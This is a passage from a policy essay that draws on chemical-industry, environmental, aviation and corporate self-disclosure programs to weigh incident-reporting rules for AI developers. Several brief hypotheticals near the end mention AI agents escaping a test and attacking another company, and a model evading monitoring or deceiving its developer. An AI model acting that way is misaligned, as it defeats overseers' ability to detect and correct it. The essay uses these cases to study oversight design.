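For almost fifty years, American chemical companies have faced the same choice as the students, with far more money at stake. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 is probably the closest older parallel to the AI laws. It requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it "obtains information" reasonably supporting the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay by former EPA officials, traces the provision to a concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers such as that of vinyl chloride, which gave workers a rare liver cancer.

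A company cannot wait to report a risk until it is sure of it, and EPA tells companies not to use a longer assessment of their own to explain away tumors or birth defects in an animal study. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, a 1994 guide for lawyers, gives the deadline as 15 working days after the company obtains the information, which happens when any employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. EPA also counts information that a reasonably prudent person in the same position could be expected to have. If a toxicologist cleaning out files finds a memo from before 1976 that describes severe health effects, the company may have to report it.

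Searching old files was therefore riskier for a chemical company than searching old logs is for an AI developer. If a company's scientists understood a study in 1980 and the company never sent it to EPA, the company was already in violation, and if it found the study again in 1990, it had to admit that it had failed to report it for ten years. Under the state AI laws, a developer that finds an incident in an unread log and reports it on time generally owes no penalty for the delay.

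### Fixed penalties for old studies

By 1990, some chemical companies were making the same argument as the lawyer in the opening example. They said EPA had changed its interpretation of section 8(e), and that its penalties were high enough to discourage them from auditing past studies and reporting what they found. EPA denied changing its interpretation, but in February 1991 it offered them a one-time settlement, set out in *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991).

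A company that joined agreed to search its files for reportable studies and submit them. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA gave up its other civil claims over the late reporting of those studies. If the company wrongly decided a study was not reportable and withheld it, EPA could still pursue the ordinary penalty. A company official had to certify that the final report was true, accurate and complete.

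The law then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so a study reported one year late could in theory cost a company more than $9 million. Under the program, a company could instead calculate its penalty in advance. The penalty was also capped, so a company paying $6,000 per study reached the maximum with its 167th and owed nothing more for any further studies it found. The original agreement required participants to accept that each submission was a violation, but within months EPA changed the wording so that a company "neither admits nor denies" a violation.

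About 125 companies registered and sent in thousands of studies, according to the *Practitioner's Guide*. This is good evidence that companies held a large amount of unreported information, and that many would look for it if the terms were predictable. It is weaker evidence that high penalties had stopped them from looking before, because EPA lowered the penalties at the same time as it distributed clearer guidance and warned that it would pursue companies that did not join. The guide attributes the program to a realization that EPA and industry had different understandings of what was reportable. Some companies may therefore have left studies in their files because they thought they did not have to report them.

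The number of studies also overstates the number of hidden dangers. Submitting a borderline study cost $6,000, while withholding it might cost millions, so a sensible company would submit it. The program rewarded companies for finding studies already in their records, which resembles incident review, and not for running new experiments, which would be closer to red-teaming.

EPA used the same design in individual settlements. In 1998 it charged the computer maker Hewlett-Packard with several TSCA violations, including a failure to give notice of a new chemical. Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities. The settlement set a penalty for each type of violation the audit might find and capped the total for the audit at $600,000. The audit found enough violations to reach the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The settlement committed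 Hewlett-Packard to the audit, and the cap only limited what the company would pay for the violations found.

### What DuPont did not report

DuPont also took part in the 1991 program and signed its settlement in 1996. Its later case shows that a discount can achieve little when a company doesn't want to hand over information or doesn't believe it has to.

DuPont began using the chemical PFOA in connection with Teflon products at a West Virginia plant in 1951. In 1981 it obtained data from pregnant workers and their babies indicating that PFOA passed from mother to fetus. EPA did not have this information until March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent the agency company documents. The documents also indicated that by 1987 DuPont understood that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own exposure guideline allowed.

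EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004 and settled it in December 2005. DuPont paid a $10.25 million penalty and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. Of the eight alleged violations the settlement covered, seven concerned section 8(e) and one concerned a request for toxicity data under DuPont's hazardous-waste permit.

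In a memorandum in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, EPA's enforcement chief, Nakayama (2005), explains how the agency arrived at this amount. The 1981 data had gone unreported for 7,204 days. At the statutory daily maximum, the fine for that violation alone would have been $183.8 million. But if a judge found that the failure to report had not directly disrupted EPA's work on the risk, EPA's penalty policy would reduce the fine to one-thirtieth, or $6.1 million. If the judge counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would be $16.6 million. No judge had ever imposed the full daily penalty under section 8(e).

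Had DuPont submitted the 1981 data under the audit program, the stipulated penalty for a human study would have been $15,000, or less if the company had already reached the cap. By then the theoretical fine for not reporting the data was above $90 million. DuPont was prepared to argue that the data only confirmed animal findings it had already reported, so it may have believed that it did not have to report them. But a document about a chemical reaching unborn children is also useful to people suing the company, and EPA's program gave no protection from their lawsuits. The memorandum does not show which consideration mattered.

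The audit program made enforcement harder. While it ran, EPA postponed the part on environmental contamination and issued a series of amendments and waivers. DuPont claimed these excused it from reporting the drinking-water results. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the documents, and EPA limited the penalty it sought on that count to the period before the 1996 settlement. A regulator that offers leniency needs to define exactly which reports the offer covers, or a company can later use it to justify not reporting.

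EPA saw the settlement as a deterrent. The penalty was more than ten times the largest previous one under section 8(e), and Nakayama reported a "significant increase" in submissions after the 2004 complaint. He gave no figures, and the agency had an interest in saying its case had worked. Still, the models predict such an increase among companies that already know about a risk. Some of the submissions did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, so companies may also have become more cautious about leaving things out.

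DuPont later paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Neither case shows whether any company responded by testing fewer chemicals. A lawyer could conclude from the DuPont case that a company should report at once, or that it should never test its workers' blood.

### Whether companies tested less

Many commercial chemicals went untested for decades after 1976. Wagner (2004), a legal scholar, cites a finding that as of 1984 more than 38,000 substances in commerce, about 80% of the total, had no toxicity testing. By the chemical industry's own estimate, at least a third of the chemicals made in the largest volumes lacked a basic set of safety tests in 1998. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, put the share at 71%. Wagner blames much of this on companies' preference for ignorance. She argues that research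 on harm rarely earns a company anything, and that existing laws do not require this research and penalize companies that do it by regulating them more.

These untested chemicals don't show that section 8(e) reduced testing, because testing may already have been low. Auer and colleagues report that little or nothing was known about the effects of thousands of chemicals before the act. To show that the reporting duty reduced testing, a researcher would need to know how much testing companies did before it, or how much similar companies did without it. Neither Wagner nor the EPA veterans provide that comparison.

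The act also had a larger gap than its reporting rule, because it did not require manufacturers to provide toxicity data for chemicals already on the market. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) reconstructs how industry and Congress negotiated over testing while the act was being drafted. EPA could order tests by issuing a rule, but it usually had to show first, among other things, that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk, which is hard to do without tests. Between 1976 and 2009, it ordered testing for only about 200 of the roughly 60,000 chemicals on the market when the act passed. Inexpensive laboratory screens for genetic damage were available by then, so cost alone does not explain the gap.

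Companies generally did not test new chemicals before making them either, according to the Government Accountability Office (2005), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They had to notify EPA first, but they did not have to test. EPA instead estimated toxicity from chemicals with similar structures. By not testing, a company could avoid the cost of the test, the possible duty to report the result, and any regulation that might follow. The missing tests are consistent with the theory that reporting duties discourage investigation, but they are equally consistent with companies declining to pay for tests that nobody required.

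There is some evidence that strict disclosure penalties do not discourage companies from investigating risks. Auer and colleagues counted more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports that companies sent to EPA between 1977 and 2016. In the late 1990s, such reports alerted the agency to PFOS, a stain-repellent chemical related to PFOA, and its American manufacturer then phased it out. Many reports contained toxicity results, so the duty to report did not end testing. However, the total includes accidents and the studies from the 1991 program, and it does not show how many tests companies chose not to run.

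In the late 1990s, after the Environmental Defense Fund publicized the missing data, manufacturers began volunteering to test high-volume chemicals. The group's announcement, *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, described a program to finish tests on 2,800 chemicals within five years instead of the expected 40. EPA later issued test rules for some chemicals that no company had sponsored. Public embarrassment and the prospect of compulsory testing were enough to make companies test their chemicals, even though Section 8(e), which remained in force throughout, required them to report bad results.

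### The terms of EPA's Audit Policy

The 1991 program covered one reporting duty for a limited time. In December 1995, EPA adopted the Audit Policy, a standing policy of reducing penalties for self-disclosed violations of federal environmental law in general. A 2000 revision was still in use in 2025, when companies filed most disclosures through an online system. The policy is guidance on how EPA will use its discretion, and Congress has not written it into law.

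| Condition | What the company must do or show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or order required the monitoring that revealed the violation |
| Prompt disclosure | It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery |
| Independence | It acted before the government or a private plaintiff found the violation or was likely to |
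| Correction | It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days of discovery |
| Prevention | It took steps to stop the violation from recurring |
| No repeat violations | It had no closely related violation at the same facility in three years, and no pattern of them across its facilities in five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious actual harm, presented no possible imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement |
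| Cooperation | It gave EPA the information needed to judge the disclosure |

The 21 days begin when anyone working for the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. This resembles the reasonable-belief wording in the New York and Illinois AI laws.

An EPA fine has one part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers whatever the company saved by breaking the law. EPA waives the first part for a company that meets all nine conditions and cuts it by 75% for one that meets every condition except systematic discovery. EPA can still collect the savings in either case, so that a company cannot profit by putting off buying an expensive filter for three years and then reporting the violation. EPA also generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of the company, though individuals can still face charges.

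The exclusions deny credit in the cases where people outside the company most need to know. A company that discovers it has seriously harmed somebody gets no penalty reduction for disclosing it. This is justified, since a polluter should not be able to escape punishment by reporting itself first. But a company that hasn't looked yet can't tell whether it will find a missing form or a contaminated well, and the policy offers leniency only for the missing form. The requirement that discovery be voluntary has a similar effect, because violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify.

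### What companies disclosed

In the policy's first months, 53 companies disclosed violations. EPA's newsletter reported that by April 1996 the agency had settled with 13 of them and waived the penalties of 12. One company disclosed that it had been unsafely storing 65 large electrical capacitors containing PCBs, toxic chemicals that build up in the body. It disposed of them properly, and EPA waived its entire $15,000 penalty.

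*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy with those that EPA detected through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-disclosed violation was relatively minor, and many of these violations concerned reports or records. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore questioned EPA's use of the number of disclosures as proof of the policy's success.

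Companies may have found serious violations and kept quiet about them, or they may have audited mainly for violations that are easy to find and safe to admit. The comparison is also biased, because EPA's inspectors look for serious offenders and will find worse violations than the average company has. Pfaff and Sanchirico could observe only violations that companies disclosed or inspectors detected, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

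Finding a paperwork violation is also a different task from finding an unknown hazard. An auditor looking for missing forms can check a list of required ones in an afternoon. No checklist called for DuPont's 1981 data. Someone had to think of studying pregnant workers, pay for the tests and accept that the results might be bad. A policy that gets companies to file thousands of late forms may have little influence on the decision to run such a study, and AI developers looking for unfamiliar behavior in their models mostly face that kind of decision.

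In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used the Audit Policy, combining disclosures with data on enforcement, state laws and the facilities themselves. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for violations they disclosed. Leniency and the threat of being caught therefore seem to work together, which fits the economists' reasoning that a reduced penalty has little value to a company that never expects to face the full one.

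Inspected facilities might also disclose more without any change in their company's attitude to auditing. Inspectors may point managers toward a problem, or may visit facilities that already have more problems to disclose. Short and Toffel measured disclosures, so their data can't distinguish a facility that audited carefully and found nothing from one that never audited.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar facilities that had not. After disclosing, facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, and regulators shifted enforcement away from them. The improvement is encouraging because it suggests that companies weren't just confessing to trivial violations to be left alone, in which case regulators would have been wrong to inspect them less. But companies choose whether to disclose,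 so disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A new manager who intends to clean up a plant may start by disclosing violations and then improve the plant, and matching facilities on their past records can't fully account for the manager's intentions.

In *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?*, Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied auditing more directly and found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous-waste rules at manufacturing facilities in Michigan. An audit may fix existing violations without changing the practices that cause new ones. This result is a reason not to treat the number of audits as a measure of safety, but it doesn't show whether penalties affect that number.

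### What companies said about penalties

Surveys can provide evidence about audits that never happened, which disclosure records can't. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. Many also said they would audit more if the government stopped penalizing them for problems they found, reported and corrected themselves. Judging by these answers, penalties both motivate companies to audit and limit how much they do.

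The first answer describes what the companies were already doing, whereas the second is a prediction about a hypothetical reform. The prediction came from businesses that stood to gain from the reform, while legislators and EPA were debating it. It may still be accurate, but it should count for less than a measured change in behavior.

EPA later asked companies that had used the Audit Policy whether they would have disclosed their violations without it. In the responses EPA published, several said yes, citing company policy or a wish to comply with the law. One said no, because it would have had no protection from fines, and another was unsure but called the Audit Policy "a clear motivator". These companies were answering their own regulator, so they had reason to present themselves as law-abiding. EPA did not ask companies that had decided against auditing.

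State laws offered a better test. By the late 1990s, many states had passed audit privilege laws, which keep audit reports out of legal proceedings, or immunity laws, which remove penalties for disclosed violations. If companies were auditing less because they feared penalties or having their audits used as evidence in court, facilities in those states should have audited more. A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which advises state lawmakers, found no significant difference in how much facilities audited between states with and without such laws.

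States did not adopt these laws at random, and many of the laws were only a few years old, so companies may not have known about them or trusted them yet. Federal regulators could also still bring their own cases. Even so, the evaluation is evidence against a large chilling effect on routine environmental audits. It does not necessarily conflict with Short and Toffel's finding that immunity increased disclosure. A company that already audits to find problems before inspectors do may still need a promise of immunity before it tells the state what it found.

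## The record of non-punitive reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have made promises like that for half a century. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots, airlines and aircraft makers, and can fine them or suspend their licenses, but it gives up some of that power in exchange for information. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count at least eight voluntary FAA programs for aviation workers alone.

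AI developers are companies, so their closest match in aviation is the program in which airlines and manufacturers report their own violations to the FAA. People who want non-punitive reporting for AI usually cite a more famous program, in which individuals report mistakes to NASA.

### Individuals who report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation authority, says the crash led to the first American reporting system. The FAA started the program in 1975 but soon arranged for NASA to collect the reports, because it expected people to report more freely if their names never reached the regulator. NASA's part is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

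Suppose a pilot mistakenly descends below her assigned altitude and notices a minute later. Nobody is hurt. She describes what happened on a NASA form, which has a strip for her name and contact details. NASA staff may call her with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to her as a receipt. They keep no copy of the strip and delete anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else. NASA publishes findings from the reports and sends urgent warnings to the FAA without naming her.

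The FAA might still hear about the descent from someone else, such as a controller who saw it on radar. It can't use her report against her, but it can open a case on the other evidence and formally find that she broke the rules. If she then produces the stamped strip, the FAA imposes no fine or suspension.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits the waiver of penalties for people who report their own violations. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the person must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show a lack of competence, and NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

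The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to Boldmethod, a website for pilots, and the FAA says nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. Those are good signs that people trust it, but they don't show how many people chose not to report, or how many reports led to a repair.

### Airline employees and the review committee

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement covering one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics. An employee who makes a mistake reports it to the airline's program manager, who passes it to a committee with one representative from each party. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what should happen next, such as extra training. FAA guidance defined consensus on the committee as the voluntary agreement of all the representatives, so no party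 could be outvoted (FAA, 2002).

If the committee accepts the report, the employee can expect no legal penalties or discipline for what the report describes. The committee is supposed to reject reports of crimes and of "intentional disregard for safety". One example from the FAA is a first officer who claimed to have completed the preflight inspection but never checked the top of the wing for ice.

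*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, described problems with the non-punitive reporting program. By then 73 airlines took part, but pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had recently ended their programs, and Delta's pilots had gone without one from December 2006 to January 2009. Many pilots regarded compulsory simulator sessions and flying tests as punishment, whatever the airline called them. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether a company could discipline a pilot for a reported event if it had learned of the event some other way.

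These disputes suggest that a regulator's promise does little to protect people who report errors if their employer can still punish them. They also show how hard it is to separate correction from punishment, since a pilot who reports a navigation error may well need retraining. US Airways had restored its program by the time of the audit, and American was doing so. The auditors give no figures for how many reports the airlines lost while the programs had lapsed, so the lapses are evidence of distrust but don't show how much it affected reporting.

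The audit began with a complaint about leniency. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked the committee to accept the accident into the program, and it did. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline, and he first saw the report at the committee's meeting, a week after the death. An FAA investigation recommended a $55,000 penalty against the airline, while the pilots received letters of warning. The auditors thought accidents didn't belong in the program, because its purpose is to uncover what would otherwise stay hidden and the authorities investigate every accident anyway.

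The auditors tried to find out how often other committees had accepted accidents, but the airlines kept the records and confidentiality rules barred the auditors from seeing them. The FAA had no national data either. Its quarterly reports generally gave the number of submissions but not what they were about, and the same problems and remedies appeared quarter after quarter. Secrecy may well have encouraged employees to report, but it also made it very difficult for anyone outside an airline to check whether the reports made flying safer.

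### Companies that disclose their own violations

A company that finds it has broken an FAA rule can avoid a penalty by reporting and correcting the violation, if it meets five conditions listed in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The company must notify the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation and before the FAA learns of it elsewhere. The violation must be neither reckless nor intentional, and must not cast doubt on the company's fitness to hold its license. The company must also stop the violation immediately and propose a "comprehensive fix" that includes a later audit of whether it worked.

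If the FAA accepts the report and the company completes the fix, the FAA takes no action against the company. If the FAA rejects the report because it doesn't meet the conditions, the FAA investigates and may use the whole report as evidence. A company therefore takes a risk by disclosing, but can reduce it by knowing the conditions in advance. If there was no violation, the FAA closes the matter and can't use the report as evidence.

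The FAA normally gives a company no credit for disclosing a violation the agency already knows about. But it may still accept a disclosure if its staff find the violation during a joint audit that the company volunteered for, which gives companies a reason to let inspectors in.

| | Reporting to NASA (ASRS) | Airline action programs (ASAP) | Company disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other individuals | Employees of participating airlines | Airlines, repair stations, manufacturers and other license holders |
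| Who receives the report | NASA | A committee of the airline, the FAA and usually a union | The FAA |
| Deadline | 10 days to qualify for the penalty waiver | The committee has discretion over late reports | Normally 24 hours after detection |
| Protection | No fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record a violation | Corrective action instead of a penalty | No FAA action against the company |
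| Main exclusions | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, incompetence | Crimes, intentional disregard for safety | Intentional violations, violations the FAA already knows about |

Aircraft manufacturers have had their own voluntary disclosure program since 2016. Of the aviation programs, it most closely resembles an AI developer's position because it covers the design and production of a product. FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) gives no protection to a company that falsifies records or misses a legal deadline for reporting a failure, malfunction or defect. If California offered AI developers the same terms, a developer could get credit for admitting that it had accidentally skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but not if it had failed to report a critical safety incident on time.

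To take part, a manufacturer must also agree to suspend the time limit for legal action, so that it can't promise a repair, delay until the limit expires and then do nothing. For minor problems, it can sign an agreement in advance and disclose them in batches, as rarely as once a quarter. This is a sensible way to keep trivial disclosures from crowding out serious ones.

Companies don't automatically trust these promises. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) reports that the FAA issued a notice in 2023 explaining when it would take enforcement action over voluntarily reported violations, hoping to persuade more maintenance firms and commercial operators to join the programs.

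### Denmark's compulsory reports

The best-known before-and-after figures come from Denmark. Until 1997 Danish pilots filed reports with an authority that had no legal power to keep them secret. That year, the freedom of information act forced the authority to reveal the contents of some reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen.

In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members didn't report incidents. Parliament took up the matter, and a law that came into force in August 2001 made reporting compulsory and failing to report punishable by a fine. But a person who reports within 72 hours cannot be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of the report, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom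 of information requests, and an official who leaks one commits an offense.

Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. The earlier reports were therefore apparently all of this kind, and the like-for-like increase was about threefold rather than 65-fold. The other 900 or so reports covered events that controllers had not been reporting at all, many of them small deviations or technical faults.

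Pilots had a reporting system before the law, so their figures are easier to compare. Their reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented at an international conference. Across all categories, the authority received 3,617 reports in 2002.

The threefold rise in reports of the most serious kind probably came mostly from greater candor, since it's very unlikely that Danish controllers suddenly allowed three times as many near-collisions. But the law introduced mandatory reporting, immunity and secrecy together, along with an extensive briefing campaign, and the figures can't separate their effects. Advocates of strict penalties for silence could therefore cite Denmark with as much justification as advocates of immunity.

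The earlier fall in reports isolates the effect of publicity better, because the authority could no longer keep reports secret but had gained no new power to compel or punish. A Dutch case similarly isolates the effect of prosecution. In 1998 a Delta airliner taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to stop because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court. The court didn't punish them, but reports from Dutch controllers fell by 50%, as Moxon wrote for FlightGlobal. Neither case has a comparison group, and the Dutch figure comes from the air traffic agency, which disliked the prosecution. Still, both changes are large and in the expected direction. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere, with reports rising when systems become confidential and falling sharply when courts threaten to expose the people who made them.

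A loss of separation usually has at least two witnesses, a pilot and a controller. Under the Danish system, if the controller made the mistake, the pilot must report it, and the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). A controller who stays silent therefore breaks the law and risks being exposed by the pilot's report without immunity. Short and Toffel found the same combination in American factories.

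### How to read a rising count

A rise in reports can mean that people are more honest about what they notice, that they are looking harder, or that more things are going wrong. It can also come from a change in paperwork. After American controllers got their own protected program, their share of the reports reaching NASA rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. That sounds like a sudden outbreak of candor, but NASA had begun to receive copies of reports that controllers filed in the new program, so a controller no longer had to write to NASA separately. (NASA's staff did say that the reports had become more candid and detailed, which is harder to explain by copying.)

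Danish figures on runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it shouldn't, are a good example of the difficulty. Christensen gives the number of incursions reported in private aviation each year:

| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The authority ran a campaign against runway incursions in autumn 2002. Reported incursions doubled in 2003, which could easily be a result of the campaign, because pilots had just learned what to report. The later fall could mean that runways became safer or that pilots grew tired of reporting. Safer runways seem the better explanation, since the total number of reports stayed at around 3,700 a year. The authority had also used the reports to trace the problem mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, which gave it something specific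 to fix.

An independent estimate of how many events occurred makes a reporting system much easier to judge. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Nobody can calculate such a percentage for near misses inside AI companies, because outsiders have no separate record to compare with the reports. If a developer reported 40 incidents this year and 10 last year, a regulator would have to check how many logs the developer's staff had read each year before drawing any conclusion.

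Most aviation reports also come from people who saw the event happen. A pilot who descended too far, for example, doesn't need to search for her mistake. The Danish and Dutch figures are therefore good evidence that fear of exposure and punishment makes people withhold what they know, but very little evidence about whether fear stops a company from investigating its own risks.

### Southwest's uninspected aircraft

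In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks in the fuselage. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered, by its own account, that it had missed required inspections, and it told an FAA inspector the next day. The violation affected 46 aircraft.

FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft it hadn't inspected. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the FAA inspector instead encouraged the airline to file a formal voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19. Southwest stated that it was now in compliance, but it had not inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. In the eight days after Southwest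 first notified the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. Several of them landed repeatedly at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

Two other FAA inspectors reported the problem. They and Southwest officials said the inspector had knowingly let the flights continue. One of the two lost his oversight duties for five months while the FAA investigated an anonymous complaint against him, which was never substantiated. The FAA had found in its own reviews by April 2007 that the first inspector was complicit, but it did not begin enforcement action against the airline until November. It eventually proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

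Southwest violated four safety orders eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its disclosures without checking that the airline had fixed the underlying problem. The same inspector could both accept a disclosure and close the case. Southwest's manager for disclosures had previously worked under that inspector at the FAA and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving.

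The Southwest case is the strongest evidence from aviation that leniency can shield a company. But the program's rules already required the company to correct the violation before escaping a penalty, so an inspector who followed them should not have accepted the disclosure. FAA inspectors also hadn't reviewed how Southwest complied with such orders since 1999, and the cracks might have gone unnoticed for longer if the airline hadn't found them itself. The failure was in checking what the company did after disclosing. That check is especially important when a regulator offers leniency, because the offer gives a friendly inspector a respectable-looking way to excuse a serious violation.

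The auditors recommended that a more senior official review every disclosure before an inspector accepts or closes it, and that inspectors verify that companies have corrected the causes of violations. They also recommended a waiting period, such as two years, before a former inspector could represent an airline to the FAA. The FAA agreed to these changes but refused to rotate its supervisory inspectors among airlines. It only partly accepted a proposal for an independent body to investigate safety concerns raised by FAA staff.

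The FAA's current rules require a senior manager to agree to the acceptance and closure of each disclosure. A 2012 law requires the FAA to confirm that neither an inspector nor the company has previously reported a violation with the same root causes. These rules address what went wrong at Southwest fairly directly, but they still rely on FAA managers to question their own inspectors' judgment.

### What aviation doesn't leave to goodwill

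None of these programs replaces compulsory reporting. Airlines must report accidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates them. Airliners must carry flight recorders, which collect data whether or not the crew reports anything. Manufacturers must report certain defects, and a company that falsifies its records can't use the disclosure program to escape the consequences. In 2024 the FAA extended its safety management rules, which already covered large airlines, to certain manufacturers. These rules require companies to search for hazards, assess the risk from each and monitor whether their precautions work.

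Aviation regulators therefore excuse many honest mistakes but punish lying. The Danish law also fines people who fail to report. Reporting grew under these rules, which suggests that penalties for concealment do not inevitably frighten people into silence. But the authorities had also removed most of the punishment for the reported event itself, which the American state laws on AI do not do.

In New Zealand, an aircraft owner or organization that reports a serious incident must also investigate its causes and submit the findings within 90 days. Prosecutors can't use the information except in special circumstances, such as when it is false or somebody caused unnecessary danger, according to the Global Aviation Information Network. The country's aviation authority said in 2004 that people still hesitated to report, because the law made it an offense to endanger others through carelessness and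 only the authority's director could grant leniency. Protection written into law would apparently have reassured them more than the director's discretion did.

### A handful of developers

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. California's law covers only about five large developers. If one of them reported that its agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, anyone who followed the news could probably identify the developer. NASA's method could still conceal which employee made a report, as long as enough colleagues had seen the same logs, but it would do much less to protect the company. The waiver that attracts pilots to NASA's system protects their flying licenses, so it would give AI engineers no reason to report.

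The company disclosure program fits AI developers better because it doesn't depend on anonymity, but it needs detailed rules, since a company can only disclose a violation if there is a rule to violate. Southwest had missed an inspection that the FAA required at fixed intervals, whereas an AI developer's framework may commit it to very little. The FAA protects disclosures from public release, but people injured in a crash can still sue.

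Aviation's promises not to punish people who report are easiest to defend for honest mistakes. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, wrote in 2004 that organizations trying this approach judged people culpable for only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events. But an AI company's most worrying decisions may be deliberate. The FAA's terms would not protect a developer that saw a model evade its monitoring and chose to release it anyway to keep up with a competitor.

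Incidents inside an AI company also lack the independent evidence available in Denmark, where pilots may report a controller who brings two aircraft too close together, and a radar recording exists. When a model deceives its developer during internal use, the only record may be on the company's own servers, and a regulator would never learn of it unless the company looked.

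## What credit for self-disclosure has done in corporate enforcement

Prosecutors have the same difficulty with corporate crime. If a sales manager bribes a foreign official, the evidence may be a few emails and an odd invoice on the company's own computers, and the US Department of Justice may never hear about it unless the company comes forward. Since 2016 the department has promised lighter treatment to companies that disclose their own crimes, and has revised the terms several times to encourage more companies to report.

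The sums are much larger than the fines in the state AI laws. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's annual count, lists 74 public corporate cases for 2025 with total recoveries of about $4.4 billion, or $59 million each on average. (A few very large cases raise the average.)

### What a company must do and what it gets

The Department of Justice's current policy dates from March 2026 and covers every federal corporate crime except antitrust offenses, according to its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*. If a company voluntarily discloses its crime, cooperates fully and deals with the causes, the department will decline to prosecute it (a "declination") unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company still has to give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims.

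The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, as revised in May 2025, defines these terms in detail. A disclosure is voluntary only if the department did not already know about the crime, the company had no existing duty to tell the department, and exposure was not imminent. The company must also prove that it came forward reasonably promptly after learning of the crime. The 2026 policy is largely consistent with the 2025 version, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

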